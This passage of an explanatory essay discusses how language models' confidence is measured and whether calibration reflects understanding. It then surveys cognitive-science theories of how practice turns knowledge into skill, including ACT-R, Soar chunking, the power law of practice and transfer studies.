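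Researchers measure that second ability, called discrimination, with a score known as AUROC. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Pick one correct answer and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you would win, with 0.5 being no better than a coin flip. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is sensitive to both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. For the 200 answers above, the scores are:

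| What the system states | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for one half, 60% for the other | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.245 |
| 65% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.228 |
| 70% for one half, 60% for the other | 0 | 0.55 | 0.225 |

The constant forecast even gets a better Brier score than the original figures, because the original system's confidence varies more than its slight ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones justifies. The constant forecast is clearly last only on AUROC.

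So calibration cannot be enough for understanding, since a system can achieve it by tallying its past results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note that a model can push its ECE towards zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but they still want developers to report calibration alongside every test score. They checked the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration this way. Their argument is about trust. If two models are both right 90% of the time, the one that flags its likely errors is much more useful. That seems correct whether or not either model understands anything.

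Discrimination is harder to fake than calibration, but it isn't enough for understanding either. LOOK-UP could discriminate very well by reporting high confidence only for the times in its table.

### How the signals compare

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared the signals in 23 variants of openly available models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement over ten attempts, then hedged wording such as "probably", which the team converted into numbers using ratings by native speakers. Stated percentages were the worst calibrated and tended to be multiples of five. The verbal methods sometimes put confidence below 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess is right 25% of the time.

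The ranking did not hold when the team removed the answer options and tested a smaller group of models. Hedged wording then had an ECE of 0.490, better than the 0.537 for token probabilities, though both are very poor. The reversal fits the earlier point about wording, since in free text a token's probability partly reflects how natural the phrasing is.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that three signals differed widely in how well they predicted whether one small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, was correct. The model answered 57% of 1,000 trivia questions correctly but gave near-maximum confidence almost 98% of the time, so its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554. A measure of how widely it spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701. A third signal, based on ten attempts at each question, reached 0.999, but it seems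 to count how many of those attempts were correct, which requires an answer key. The model got most questions either always right or always wrong, so the count predicted any further attempt almost perfectly. A user without the key could see only whether the ten answers agreed, which doesn't establish that they are correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

Cacioli then trained the model to state confidence in line with that count. The first attempt, which was preregistered, failed. It used only questions that the model usually got right, so the target confidence was high in almost every training example. In an exploratory second attempt that included the other questions, AUROC rose to 0.774, meaning that the model's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The model now almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence, and its answers at 95%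 were right 77% of the time. Its overall accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

### Where a stated percentage comes from

A model asked for its confidence might make up a figure on the spot, or it might report an assessment of its answer that it had already formed. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a model that their employer, Google DeepMind, develops. They examined the model's activations, the numbers its units compute as it processes text.

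Gemma processes text from start to end, so its activations at one point cannot depend on anything later in the text. In the experiment, the researchers gave it a trivia question and its own answer, then a line break, and only then a request to rate its confidence. Any information in the activations at the line break that affects the rating must therefore have been there before the request.

The researchers took the activations at the line break from a question where the model had rated its confidence low and copied them into one where it had rated its confidence high. The rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings did not produce these shifts, and neither did swaps at the next token. In another test, they erased the model's information about the answer, and its confidence dropped to the lowest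 level. Restoring the activations at the line break alone brought back only part of the original rating, so the line break is probably one route among several.

The stored assessment also contains information beyond how probable the answer's words were. Six measures based on token probabilities together accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break accounted for 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra information as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. This is plausible, but the figures don't show what the model is evaluating or whether it does so by grasping the subject. The model's confidence ratings were moderately good, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

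Other models state far too much confidence, and in *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts responsible. They had two models with about three billion weights each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and changed nothing else. In some cases the model then leaned much less towards high ratings, which means it had been more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

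The team used these cases to trace which connections between the model's components pushed the rating up. Cutting these connections, fewer than 0.6% of those possible, removed 74–79% of the lean towards high ratings. Adjusting ten of the components involved reduced ECE on a full set of questions from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama.

An ECE near zero, like Llama's, could also come from a model that has started to state the base rate for every answer. Llama's Brier score after the adjustment was 0.161, and a system that always gave 20% as its confidence and was right 20% of the time would score 0.16. The researchers got this result by overwriting activations with an average, which could easily flatten the ratings in that way. Without a measure of discrimination, it is hard to say whether the adjusted model's ratings separated good answers from bad ones any better than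 before.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, suggest that models have information about their own accuracy but that their stated confidence doesn't reflect it. They trained a simple reader, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. In one model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the true rates. A second probe could predict the model's stated confidence. Each probe relies on a direction in the activations, and the two directions were almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical. In a related comparison, where the model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the accuracy and confidence directions were largely opposite, with a similarity of −0.63.

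This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that stated confidence reflects a real assessment of the answer. But the two groups studied mostly different models and prompts, and part of the conflict is only apparent. Two patterns of activation can be geometrically unrelated and still tend to appear together, so a model's stated confidence can contain some information about its accuracy while leaving out much of what a probe can find.

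### What an accurate internal signal would show

Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with a model's stated confidence in a more practical setting, forecasting events from news articles. They trained the probe on the activations of their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, to predict whether each forecast would be correct, then tested it on 3,020 forecasts from questions held back from training. The probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When its stated confidence was 93%, the model was right 70% of the time.

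The probe's better calibration is weak evidence that the model has information it doesn't report, because the probe was no better than the stated confidence at telling right forecasts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758). Anyone with a record of past forecasts could get much of the same improvement in calibration by reading "93%" as 70% and correcting the other figures in the same way. The evidence is stronger for a second model, GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe had both a lower ECE (0.102 against 0.255) and a higher AUROC (0.783 against 0.691).

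The researchers also trained the probe to convert activations into probabilities using records of which forecasts had come true, help that the model did not have. The probe's accuracy shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses it. Kumaran and colleagues found places in Gemma where a probe could detect confidence but changing the activations did not affect the rating.

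Even if a model has an accurate signal of its own reliability and uses it, what the signal shows about understanding depends on what it responds to. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when the news articles in the prompt contained the correct answer, but only 26–33% of the time when they did not. A signal that detected whether a likely answer was in the articles would therefore predict success quite well, without representing anything about why governments fall or teams win. The researchers did not establish that their probe works like this, but a probe that read the activations before the model had begun to reason already had an AUROC of about 0.76, which would fit such a signal.

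But if EQUATION, the program that uses the formula, became less confident as objects got lighter and broader, its confidence would be responding to part of what determines how things fall, because air slows those objects most. If its confidence fell only because feathers were rare in its records, low confidence might predict errors just as accurately but would have nothing to do with air. ECE and AUROC could be identical in the two cases. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to vary the objects' weight, shape and familiarity separately and see which of them changed the program's confidence.

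### Is high confidence belief?

People often say that a chatbot "believes" something when it answers with confidence. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) similarly define a language model as believing a statement if and only if it assigns the statement high confidence relative to the alternatives. They specify relative confidence because a model may give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence.

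The definition does not specify which signal to use, and the choice can change which beliefs we attribute to a model. Judged by its stated confidence, Cacioli's Gemma believed nearly everything it said, including hundreds of wrong answers. Its token probabilities separated wrong answers from right ones much better, so using them would give a different set of beliefs. Verbal confidence seems an especially poor guide. Zhao and colleagues could lower a model's confidence rating after it had answered, and it would be odd to say this removed its belief in an answer it had just given and would presumably give again.

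Fierro and colleagues also define a stricter notion, belief+, for definitions of knowledge that need one. A model believes+ a statement if it believes the statement, believes everything that logically follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it. The extra conditions exclude a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". These conditions would add nothing for a system whose confidence obeyed the laws of probability, provided that "high" meant some fixed level above 50%. A consequence cannot be less probable than the statement it follows from, and two contradictory statements cannot both be more than 50% likely.

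Belief+ is too strict a standard for people. Nobody believes everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, because much of it is still unproved. The standard also permits the beliefs in an old puzzle about lotteries. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, a cautious person could be 99.9% sure that any given ticket will lose. Any two of these beliefs are compatible, but they cannot all be true.

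Keeling and Street question whether language models have degrees of confidence at all, meaning mental states that help explain what the models do. They consider it plausible that they do but think the evidence is inconclusive. Probes can identify true statements from a model's activations better than chance, but the activations might be tracking something other than belief. A model could also produce well-calibrated figures by imitating how a well-calibrated person talks.

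Even if high confidence did amount to belief, a machine could believe something without understanding it. The child who knew only that faulty wiring had caused the fire could be entirely certain of it without understanding how.

### Does understanding require calibration?

The experiments with Qwen and Llama count against the strict view that a system understands a subject only if it knows how far to trust its own answers. Zhao and colleagues made their adjustments only while the models were rating answers they had already given, so calibration improved greatly but the answers could not have changed. If understanding required good calibration, the adjustments would have helped the models understand questions they had already finished answering, which seems implausible.

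Someone who holds an ability-based account might reply that judging one's own reliability is an ability too. It is, but it concerns the system itself rather than the subject. A doctor who understands heart disease well and overstates every probability by ten points has something to learn about her own judgement, but perhaps nothing about hearts. The argument works better in a weaker form. A physicist who trusted the simple formula for falling objects as much for a feather as for a steel ball would be missing something about falling. So understanding may require confidence to be higher or lower where the subject warrants it, without requiring that claims made with 90% confidence be right 90% of the time.

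People would often fail the strict version. The best-known evidence comes from Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who in 2002 described an effect they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, giving the causes that linked each step to the next. Next, they tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

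The ratings went down after participants tried to explain the mechanisms, which they understood less well than they had thought. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for the plots of films or for procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests more than general boastfulness. Understanding is supposed to be a grasp of how parts depend on one another, and people judged that grasp less accurately than their ability to recall a fact.

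These ratings are not the kind of confidence that ECE measures. A person who gives herself a five for zips is not predicting that she will be right five times out of seven, so the study cannot show how miscalibrated people are. Discovering a particular gap in their understanding may also explain only part of the drop in people's ratings. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining one thing can also expose people's illusion of understanding something unrelated. Perhaps a failed explanation makes people humbler in general.

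The philosophy paper *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may be subject to the illusion too. If they are, a strict calibration requirement would exclude many of the people we most readily credit with understanding. It seems better to say that they understand their subjects, though less deeply than they think.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI may make matters worse, because people can feel they know whatever they can easily look up. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers a more ordinary explanation, that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Most of us would explain how a wireless speaker works by saying which button to press. Someone who has done up a zip every day for thirty years has excellent evidence that they can use one, but may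 never have had reason to wonder how the slider joins the teeth.

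## How does repeated practice turn knowledge into skill?

In 1982 the psychologist John Anderson proposed that learners start with facts about what to do, and that practice turns these into procedures they can carry out without recalling the facts. The first few times a child does up a zip, for example, they have to remember to hold the bottom steady, and the job takes all their attention, whereas an adult can do it while talking.

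### From instructions to procedures

Anderson wanted to explain why people are slow and make many mistakes when they begin a new task, but eventually do it fast and almost automatically. Taatgen and Lee, in *Production Compilation*, summarise his answer as a shift from declarative to procedural knowledge. Procedural knowledge consists of production rules, each pairing conditions with an action, such as "IF the kettle has boiled, THEN pour the water."

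Learning to change gear in a car, an example from the National Academies' *Transfer*, shows how the theory works:

1. The learner memorises instructions, such as pressing the clutch pedal with the left foot and then lifting the right foot off the accelerator. General rules, which would work for any set of instructions, retrieve each one and carry it out. This is slow, because the learner can retrieve only one memory at a time, and it fails if the memory does not come.
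2. Proceduralisation writes the retrieved fact into the rule that used it. "IF memory supplies an instruction, THEN carry it out" becomes "IF the goal is to change gear, THEN press the clutch pedal".
3. Composition merges rules that run one after another, so that a single rule presses the clutch, releases the accelerator and moves the lever.
4. Tuning adjusts the results. Generalisation drops a condition or replaces a particular value with a variable, so a rule for changing from first gear to second might come to cover every change up. Specialisation adds a condition, for example that the car must be stationary before the driver selects reverse. A rule also grows stronger each time it runs.

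Anderson called the second and third steps knowledge compilation. The name comes from computing, where a compiler translates a program that people can read into one that a machine can run directly. The translated program runs fast but is hard to inspect. Similarly, an experienced driver may change gear without being aware of what her feet are doing.

The first step is a strong assumption, and Snyder and Logan's typists, who may never have memorised the keyboard, are a problem for it.

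Anderson had abandoned this version of knowledge compilation by 1998. He had found little evidence for it, and simulated learners picked up faulty rules that trapped them in endless loops or made them stop too soon. Composition was also too powerful. Someone who adds three numbers first adds two of them and then adds the third to the total. Taatgen and Lee point out that composition could merge these steps into one rule that added any three numbers at once, which people generally cannot do however much they practise.

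### Production compilation in ACT-R

Niels Taatgen and Anderson's replacement, production compilation, became part of ACT-R, the cognitive architecture that grew out of Anderson's earlier work. Suppose an experimenter tells a learner that "vanilla" goes with 7, then shows the word and waits for the number. At first, two general rules do the work:

- IF a word is on the screen, THEN retrieve the number that goes with it.
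- IF memory has supplied a number, THEN say that number.

When the two rules run in succession, production compilation removes the retrieval from the first and the condition that depended on it from the second. It then joins what is left and fills in the particular word and number:

- IF the word on the screen is "vanilla", THEN say "seven".

The learner now answers in one step without retrieving the fact. The fact stays in memory, although in ACT-R it becomes harder to retrieve if nothing else uses it. If the experimenter announced that vanilla now goes with 9, the learner could remember and repeat the new pairing while the compiled rule still produced 7. ACT-R keeps an estimate of how likely each rule is to succeed and how long it takes, so enough wrong answers would make the slower route through memory the better choice.

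A single trial doesn't create a habit. In *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, Taatgen explains that a newly compiled rule starts with a very low value, which rises each time practice produces the same rule again. A combination therefore gets used only if it recurs often.

ACT-R also allows each rule at most one retrieval from memory, which rules out an implausible rule that adds any three numbers in one step. A learner who repeatedly adds 1, 2 and 3 can compile a rule that gives 6 at once, but it works only for those numbers. Taatgen and Lee suggest that people probably learn that sum this way, but probably not the sum of 9, 3 and 4, which comes up less often.

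Compiled rules can still be wrong. Taatgen and Lee modelled a computer game in which players act as air traffic controllers, and the model could look for a similar past success and repeat it. After it had landed a DC-10 on the short runway, compilation could produce the rule "IF you have to land a DC-10, THEN use the short runway". In the game, a DC-10 can use that runway only in certain weather. Taatgen and Lee attribute the error to the strategy of copying past successes rather than to compilation. That seems fair, but compilation does let the model repeat the mistake faster.

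### Chunking in Soar

Another long-running cognitive architecture, Soar, learns new rules when its existing ones don't determine what to do next. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) calls this an impasse, in which the system has no suitable action, cannot choose between several, or has chosen one but lacks the knowledge to carry it out. Soar then opens a substate, a separate workspace in which it can plan, search its memories or break the task into smaller ones.

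If a Soar program, or agent, is working out 500 − 127 and has no rule for taking 7 from 0 in the units column, it reaches an impasse. It reasons step by step and finds that the tens digit is also 0, so it borrows from the hundreds. The 5 becomes 4, the 0 in the tens column becomes 10 and then 9, and the 0 in the units column becomes 10. The agent can now subtract 7 from 10 and write 3 in the units column.

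As soon as the answer appears in the main workspace, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it. Whatever those rules tested in the main workspace becomes a condition of a new rule, called a chunk. If they tested something that existed only in the substate, Soar traces back further, to the rule that created it. Here the conditions include the 0 above the 7, and the 0 and the 5 to its left. The chunk leaves out the 2 and the 1 in the bottom row because they played no part in the units column. Next time, the chunk supplies the answer in a single step, without an impasse.

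The chunk's usefulness depends on how general its conditions are. Soar's documentation, *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, compares two versions of the software running the same arithmetic agent. The agent learned 1,263 rules with the old method, in version 9.4, and 8 with the new one, in version 9.6.

The documentation gives one old rule and one new rule, both for a column that has to borrow across a zero. The old rule applies only if the column has 0 above 7, the next top digit to the left is 0 and the one after that is 5. It would work for 500 − 127 but not for 400 − 127 or 500 − 128. The new rule applies whenever the column's top digit is smaller than its bottom digit, the next top digit is 0 and the one after that is at least 1. There are 45 pairs of digits in which the top one is smaller, and nine possible values for the third top digit, so the new rule covers the same cases as 45 × 9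 = 405 old ones.

The old method recorded which values the agent's rules had matched, so it kept most of those values unchanged. The new method also records why they matched. The 0 and the 7 matched only because 0 is less than 7, so any pair whose first number is less than its second will also match.

With 1,263 rules, the agent was rather like LOOK-UP, the program with a table of measured falls. It would quickly solve sums whose digits it had seen in the same arrangement, but would have to work out the rest from scratch. The 8 rules also work on sums it has never seen.

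A rule can also be too general. If the chunk left out the condition that the top digit be smaller than the bottom one, the agent might borrow to take 7 from 8 and get 11. Laird says that the new method makes rules as general as possible without being over-general, and correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. So an agent that wrongly reasoned that 0 minus 7 is 7 would learn a rule that quickly gives the same wrong answer. Soar also restricts chunking to reasoning that would always give the same result, so it does not make rules from decisions that rest on numerical preferences.

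Soar's general rule for borrowing uses three subtraction facts at once (for 500 − 127, these are 10 − 1 = 9, 5 − 1 = 4 and 10 − 7 = 3). ACT-R can retrieve only one fact at a time, so it could not use such a rule if the facts had to come from memory. Taatgen and Lee regard this limit as a strength because a model of human learning should not learn to do what people cannot, but an engineer who only wanted an agent to subtract would have no reason to accept it.

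### The power law of practice

Theories of skill also have to explain the pace of improvement. The time that people take over a task usually falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The power law of practice describes this with the formula

T = B × N^(−a)

where T is the time for trial number N, B is the time for the first trial, and a sets how fast the time falls. If B is 10 seconds and a is 0.5, the fourth trial takes 5 seconds and the hundredth takes 10 ÷ √100 = 1 second. To halve the time again, to half a second, the learner has to reach trial 400. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points form a straight line.

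Rosenbloom and Newell's *Learning by Chunking* discusses an experiment by Robert Seibel in which the law held for more than 75,000 trials. On each trial, some of ten lights came on and the participant had to press the matching buttons. There are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways to have at least one light on.

Their explanation, which later shaped learning in Soar, is that practice builds chunks. A beginner responds to the lights one at a time, then learns to treat familiar pairs as units, then combines those into larger groups. A particular pattern across two lights turns up in about a quarter of trials, while one across all ten turns up about once in a thousand. So even if people learn chunks at a constant rate, each new one is useful less often than those before it.

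Rosenbloom and Newell's full program was too slow to run for more than nine trials, so they simulated 72,633 trials with a simplified version. It produced a curve of the right shape, but only after they set the chance of learning each available chunk at 1%. Without that limit, the simulated learner should have mastered all 1,023 patterns within about four passes through them. The simulation shows that chunking can produce a power law, but the slow pace of learning came from the 1% chance, which the researchers chose.

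In 2000 the psychologists Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort questioned the law itself, arguing that individual learners' curves are usually closer to an exponential, T = B × e^(−cN), where c is a constant. Each trial on an exponential curve removes the same share of the time still left to save, whereas on a power curve that share shrinks. With the figures above, the second trial on the power curve takes 29% less time than the first, while trial 101 takes only 0.5% less than trial 100.

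Averaging the results of people who each improve exponentially can produce a curve that looks like a power law. Imagine two people who both start 10 seconds above their eventual best time. One halves that excess every 10 trials and the other every 100. Their average excess falls by 28% over the first ten trials, but by only 7% over the ten trials after the hundredth. The average slows because the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain by then, even though each person's own excess is still shrinking at the same percentage rate.

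Rosenbloom and Newell had argued that finding the same law in so many tasks was evidence of a single mechanism behind them. That argument is weaker if averaging produces part of the pattern. Even a genuine power law would not show that chunking is the mechanism, because a theory that involves no new rules also predicts a power law.

### Logan's theory of remembered answers

Gordon Logan, who later worked on the typing experiment, proposed in 1988 that practice mainly adds memories. The first time people face a problem, they work it out with a general method. Each time they face it, they also store a separate memory of the occasion, called an instance. When the problem comes up again, the general method races against all the stored instances, and the first to finish provides the answer.

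The time to retrieve each instance varies at random, so the more instances there are, the more likely it is that one will be retrieved quickly. The lowest number rolled on a set of dice follows a similar pattern. It averages 3.5 with one die, 2.5 with two, 2.0 with three and 1.2 with ten, with each extra die lowering the average by less than the one before. With suitable assumptions about retrieval times, the same reasoning gives a power law, even though no procedure has become faster.

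Logan's theory predicts that practice on some problems will hardly help with others, because a new problem has no stored instances. Logan and Klapp tested this with sums such as A + 2 = C, where the digit is the number of letters to move along the alphabet. According to the National Academies chapter, participants practised with ten letters and the digits 2 to 5 for 12 sessions of nearly 500 trials each, or roughly 150 trials for each pairing of a letter with a digit.

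In the first session of adding numbers to letters, each additional step along the alphabet added 486 milliseconds to the response, as if people were counting through the letters. By the twelfth session it added only 45 milliseconds, so they could hardly still have been counting. In the thirteenth, the researchers switched to ten new letters, and the time added by each step rose nearly to its original level. Thousands of trials had made people very good at the 40 sums they practised, but had only slightly improved their general ability to add numbers to letters.

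A rule compiled in ACT-R could also explain much of this. The rule "IF the question is A + 2, THEN answer C" is no more help with a new letter than a memory of A + 2 = C. An experiment therefore has to do more than change the items to distinguish the two theories.

### Rules against examples

A production rule works in only one direction. In the programming language LISP, the function "car" returns the first item in a list. Someone can use this fact to predict what code will produce or to write code that picks out a first item, but each task needs its own rule. People who practised one of these tasks became much better at that one. A remembered example should work equally well in both directions. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, therefore tested for rules by comparing performance in the two directions, and for remembered examples by repeating problems.

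Participants first memorised eight facts, such as that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and on Monday at 4 p.m. Each fact had a hidden pattern. For skydiving, the second session was always two days later and one hour earlier than the first. The researchers then explained the point of the examples, gave participants the day and time of one session, and asked for those of the other. Participants practised working from the first session to the second for some sports, and from the second to the first for others.

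In the first experiment, 28 students practised eight patterns for four days, and each day two more of the patterns also appeared in reverse. On the last day, students did no worse in reverse on the patterns they had practised that way since the first or second day. On those they had practised in reverse only since the third or fourth day, they took 0.39 seconds longer in reverse and their error rate was 2.8 percentage points higher. The skill they gained by practising in one direction didn't fully transfer to the other, which fits the idea that practice creates production rules.

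When asked how they had solved each problem, participants in the same experiment mostly reported using a rule, even on the first day, when direction made no difference. Anderson and colleagues infer that participants first put the pattern into words, as a declarative fact, and that such a fact can be used in either direction. The reports were not very reliable, though. One participant claimed to have used an example every time, and another claimed never to have used one.

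In the second experiment, 22 students practised for five days, doing twice as much each day as in the first. For each pattern, a quarter of the problems were repeats of a single problem. The students solved these slightly faster than the rest (7.74 seconds against 8.01) and made slightly fewer errors (4.1% against 5.1%), so they seemed to be remembering some answers as well as using rules. The difference between directions emerged on about the third day, after roughly 64 trials with each pattern.

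At the end of the second experiment, the participants could not recall 37% of the eight original examples, but their error rate on the task was only 3%. The half with worse recall made slightly fewer errors than the other half, though the difference could easily be chance. This is good evidence that they no longer needed the original examples, but weaker evidence that they needed no facts at all, because someone who had forgotten Saturday at 5 p.m. might still remember "two days later, one hour earlier".

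In the third experiment, 45 people practised in three equal groups. One group repeated the same two problems for each pattern, another always had varied problems, and the third had a mixture. At the end, when every problem was new, the repetition group took 11.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for the varied group and 9.0 for the mixed group. The repetition group also had an error rate of 10.1%, compared with 4.0% and 4.5%, but individuals differed so much that the gap in errors was not statistically reliable.

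Neither theory explains all of these results. Retrieving past answers can't alone explain why practice favoured one direction on new problems, and compiling rules can't alone explain why repeating a problem brought a special benefit. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people reason from an example at first, then put the pattern into words, then develop production rules and finally remember particular answers. These stages overlap, and the same person may use several methods in one session. The effects are often a fraction of a second in answers that took six seconds or more, so people who practise in one direction gain an advantage in it but can still work in the other.

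### What carries over to a new task

If skill consists partly of rules, practising one task should help with another to the extent that the two tasks share rules. Mark Singley and Anderson tested this with text editors in an experiment they published in 1985 and returned to in 1989. Students from a secretarial school, who could type well but had never used a text editor, spent three hours a day for six days correcting marked-up pages on a computer.

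Two of the programs, ED and EDT, were line editors, which show one line of text at a time and change it in response to typed commands. The third, Emacs, shows a whole page and lets the user move a cursor around it. Some students used Emacs throughout. Others spent four days on line editors before moving to Emacs, and some of them switched from one line editor to the other after two days.

Taatgen explains how to measure the benefit of earlier practice, known as transfer:

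transfer = (first-day time − time after switching) ÷ (first-day time − time without switching) × 100%

New users of the line editor ED took 115 seconds per correction. On the third day, people who had used ED from the start took 44 seconds, and people who had switched to it after two days on EDT, another line editor, took 46 seconds. The transfer, meaning the improvement from two days on EDT as a share of the improvement from two days on ED, was therefore (115 − 46) ÷ (115 − 44) = 69 ÷ 71, or 97%.

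To predict such results, Singley and Anderson wrote 107 production rules that could simulate work in all three editors and calculated how much the editors' rules overlapped, giving more weight to frequently used rules. The table compares their predictions with the observed changes in planning time, where most of the learning took place. The last column comes from a later theory by Taatgen.

| Change of editor | Observed transfer | Predicted from shared rules | Taatgen's model |
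|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the line: ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| Finding the line: EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| Finding the line: line editors to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Changing the line: ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| Changing the line: EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| Changing the line: line editors to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

(A figure above 100% means that people who switched did slightly better than those who had used the new editor from the start.)

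The shared rules correctly predict that learning one line editor will help people more with the other line editor than with Emacs. But every prediction is too low, and people carried over about twice as much to Emacs as predicted. Taatgen suspects that production rules are too large a unit. To delete a line, the user presses D in EDT, a full stop and then D in ED, and Control and K together in Emacs. A rule that includes the keys is different for each editor, even though the rest of the step is the same.

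He therefore breaks rules into tiny operations, such as copying an item from one part of memory to another or checking whether two items match. Practice combines these operations, and some of the combinations aren't tied to any particular content. In his model, learning to count from 2 to 5 helps with working out whether a canary is an animal, because both tasks step through a series of items, from 2 to 3 to 4 to 5 or from canary to bird to animal, and stop when they reach the target.

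Taatgen's predicted figures come much closer to the observed ones, especially for Emacs. But the order of the operations greatly affects how much transfer the model predicts, and his program arranges them so that tasks overlap as much as possible. He justifies this by arguing that people also try to reuse what they know. This is plausible, but the better match still depends partly on an assumption that favours transfer. The model also predicts that transfer declines with longer training, as rules specific to one task replace general combinations.

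Sometimes a skill carries over completely even when every movement changes. In an experiment by Donald MacKay, people fluent in English and German repeated a sentence 12 times, speaking as fast as they could, and their time fell to about two seconds. They were just as fast when they switched to saying it in the other language. MacKay's explanation is that they could already pronounce both languages so well that practice had improved only their command of the sentence's meaning, which is the same in both. Handwriting doesn't carry over completely to the non-dominant hand, because that hand has had little practice at the movements.

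Skills can also fail to carry over where one would expect. The National Academies chapter reports that people trained to recognise correct flight paths became better at recognising them but no better at producing them. Results are mixed for tasks less like the one practised. A 2008 study found that training on a demanding memory exercise raised scores on a reasoning test. This encouraged hopes of a general benefit, but several attempts to repeat the finding failed.

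People often have the knowledge they need but don't notice that it applies. In an experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups, because a large force would have set off explosives. They then had to work out how a surgeon could destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without burning the healthy tissue around it. Few thought of aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions without a hint that the story was relevant.

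Ordinary training can make this worse. The psychologists Davida Charney and Lynne Reder proposed that part of a skill is recognising when to use it, and learners get no practice at that if each exercise makes the right procedure obvious. For example, a pupil who does twenty sums under the heading "Borrowing" never has to decide whether a sum requires borrowing.

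## How does learning by practice differ from becoming more certain?

A pupil who gets twenty borrowing sums right has good reason to trust the method, and she has probably become faster at it too. These changes usually come together in people, so they are easy to confuse, but either can happen in a program without the other.

### Ninety-nine successes in a row

Suppose that the Soar agent that does subtraction has a way of borrowing across a zero, as in 500 − 127, but no idea whether it works. Statisticians often represent having no idea by a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed is then

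(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This is 1/2 before the first attempt, 10/11 (about 91%) after nine successes in nine attempts, and 100/101 (about 99%) after 99 in 99.

If the agent learns only this estimate, it works through its hundredth sum exactly as it did its first, reaching the same impasse and taking the same steps. No step uses the estimate, so a rise from 91% to 99% changes none of them.

Now suppose the agent keeps no estimate but can compile rules. After a single sum, Soar writes a chunk that supplies the digit in one step next time. One success supports an estimate of only 2/3, so the method changes most when there is least evidence that it is sound. If the reasoning behind the chunk was wrong, an agent that kept an estimate would lower it to 1/11 after nine failures in nine attempts, but the chunk would keep producing wrong digits just as quickly.

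Estimates begin to matter when an agent uses them to choose between ways of acting. Soar does something similar with reinforcement learning, which is separate from chunking.

### Adjusting numbers and writing rules

A Soar rule can attach a number, called a numeric preference, to an action that the agent is considering. The number stands for the reward that the agent can expect if it takes the action. A tutorial chapter, Soar's *Part VI*, contrasts chunking, which learns in one shot, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts these numbers a little at a time. The manual chapter, Soar's *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard adjustment as

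change = α × (r + γ × Q′ − Q)

Here Q is the number for the action just taken, r is the reward that followed, and Q′ is the number for the action the agent chooses next. The constant γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how much Q changes with each update. By default, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.3.

The simplest agent in the tutorial can move left, for a reward of −1, or right, for a reward of 1, and then it stops. It keeps a number for each move, starting at 0. If it moves right, that move's number rises by 0.3 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.3. A second move to the right brings it to 0.51, and by the tenth it is about 0.97. But how high the number gets hardly affects the agent's choices. With the tutorial's settings, it takes the action with the higher number 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise, to keep exploring. It therefore goes right 95% of the time whether the number is 0.3 or 0.97,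 and the same rule carries out the move either way.

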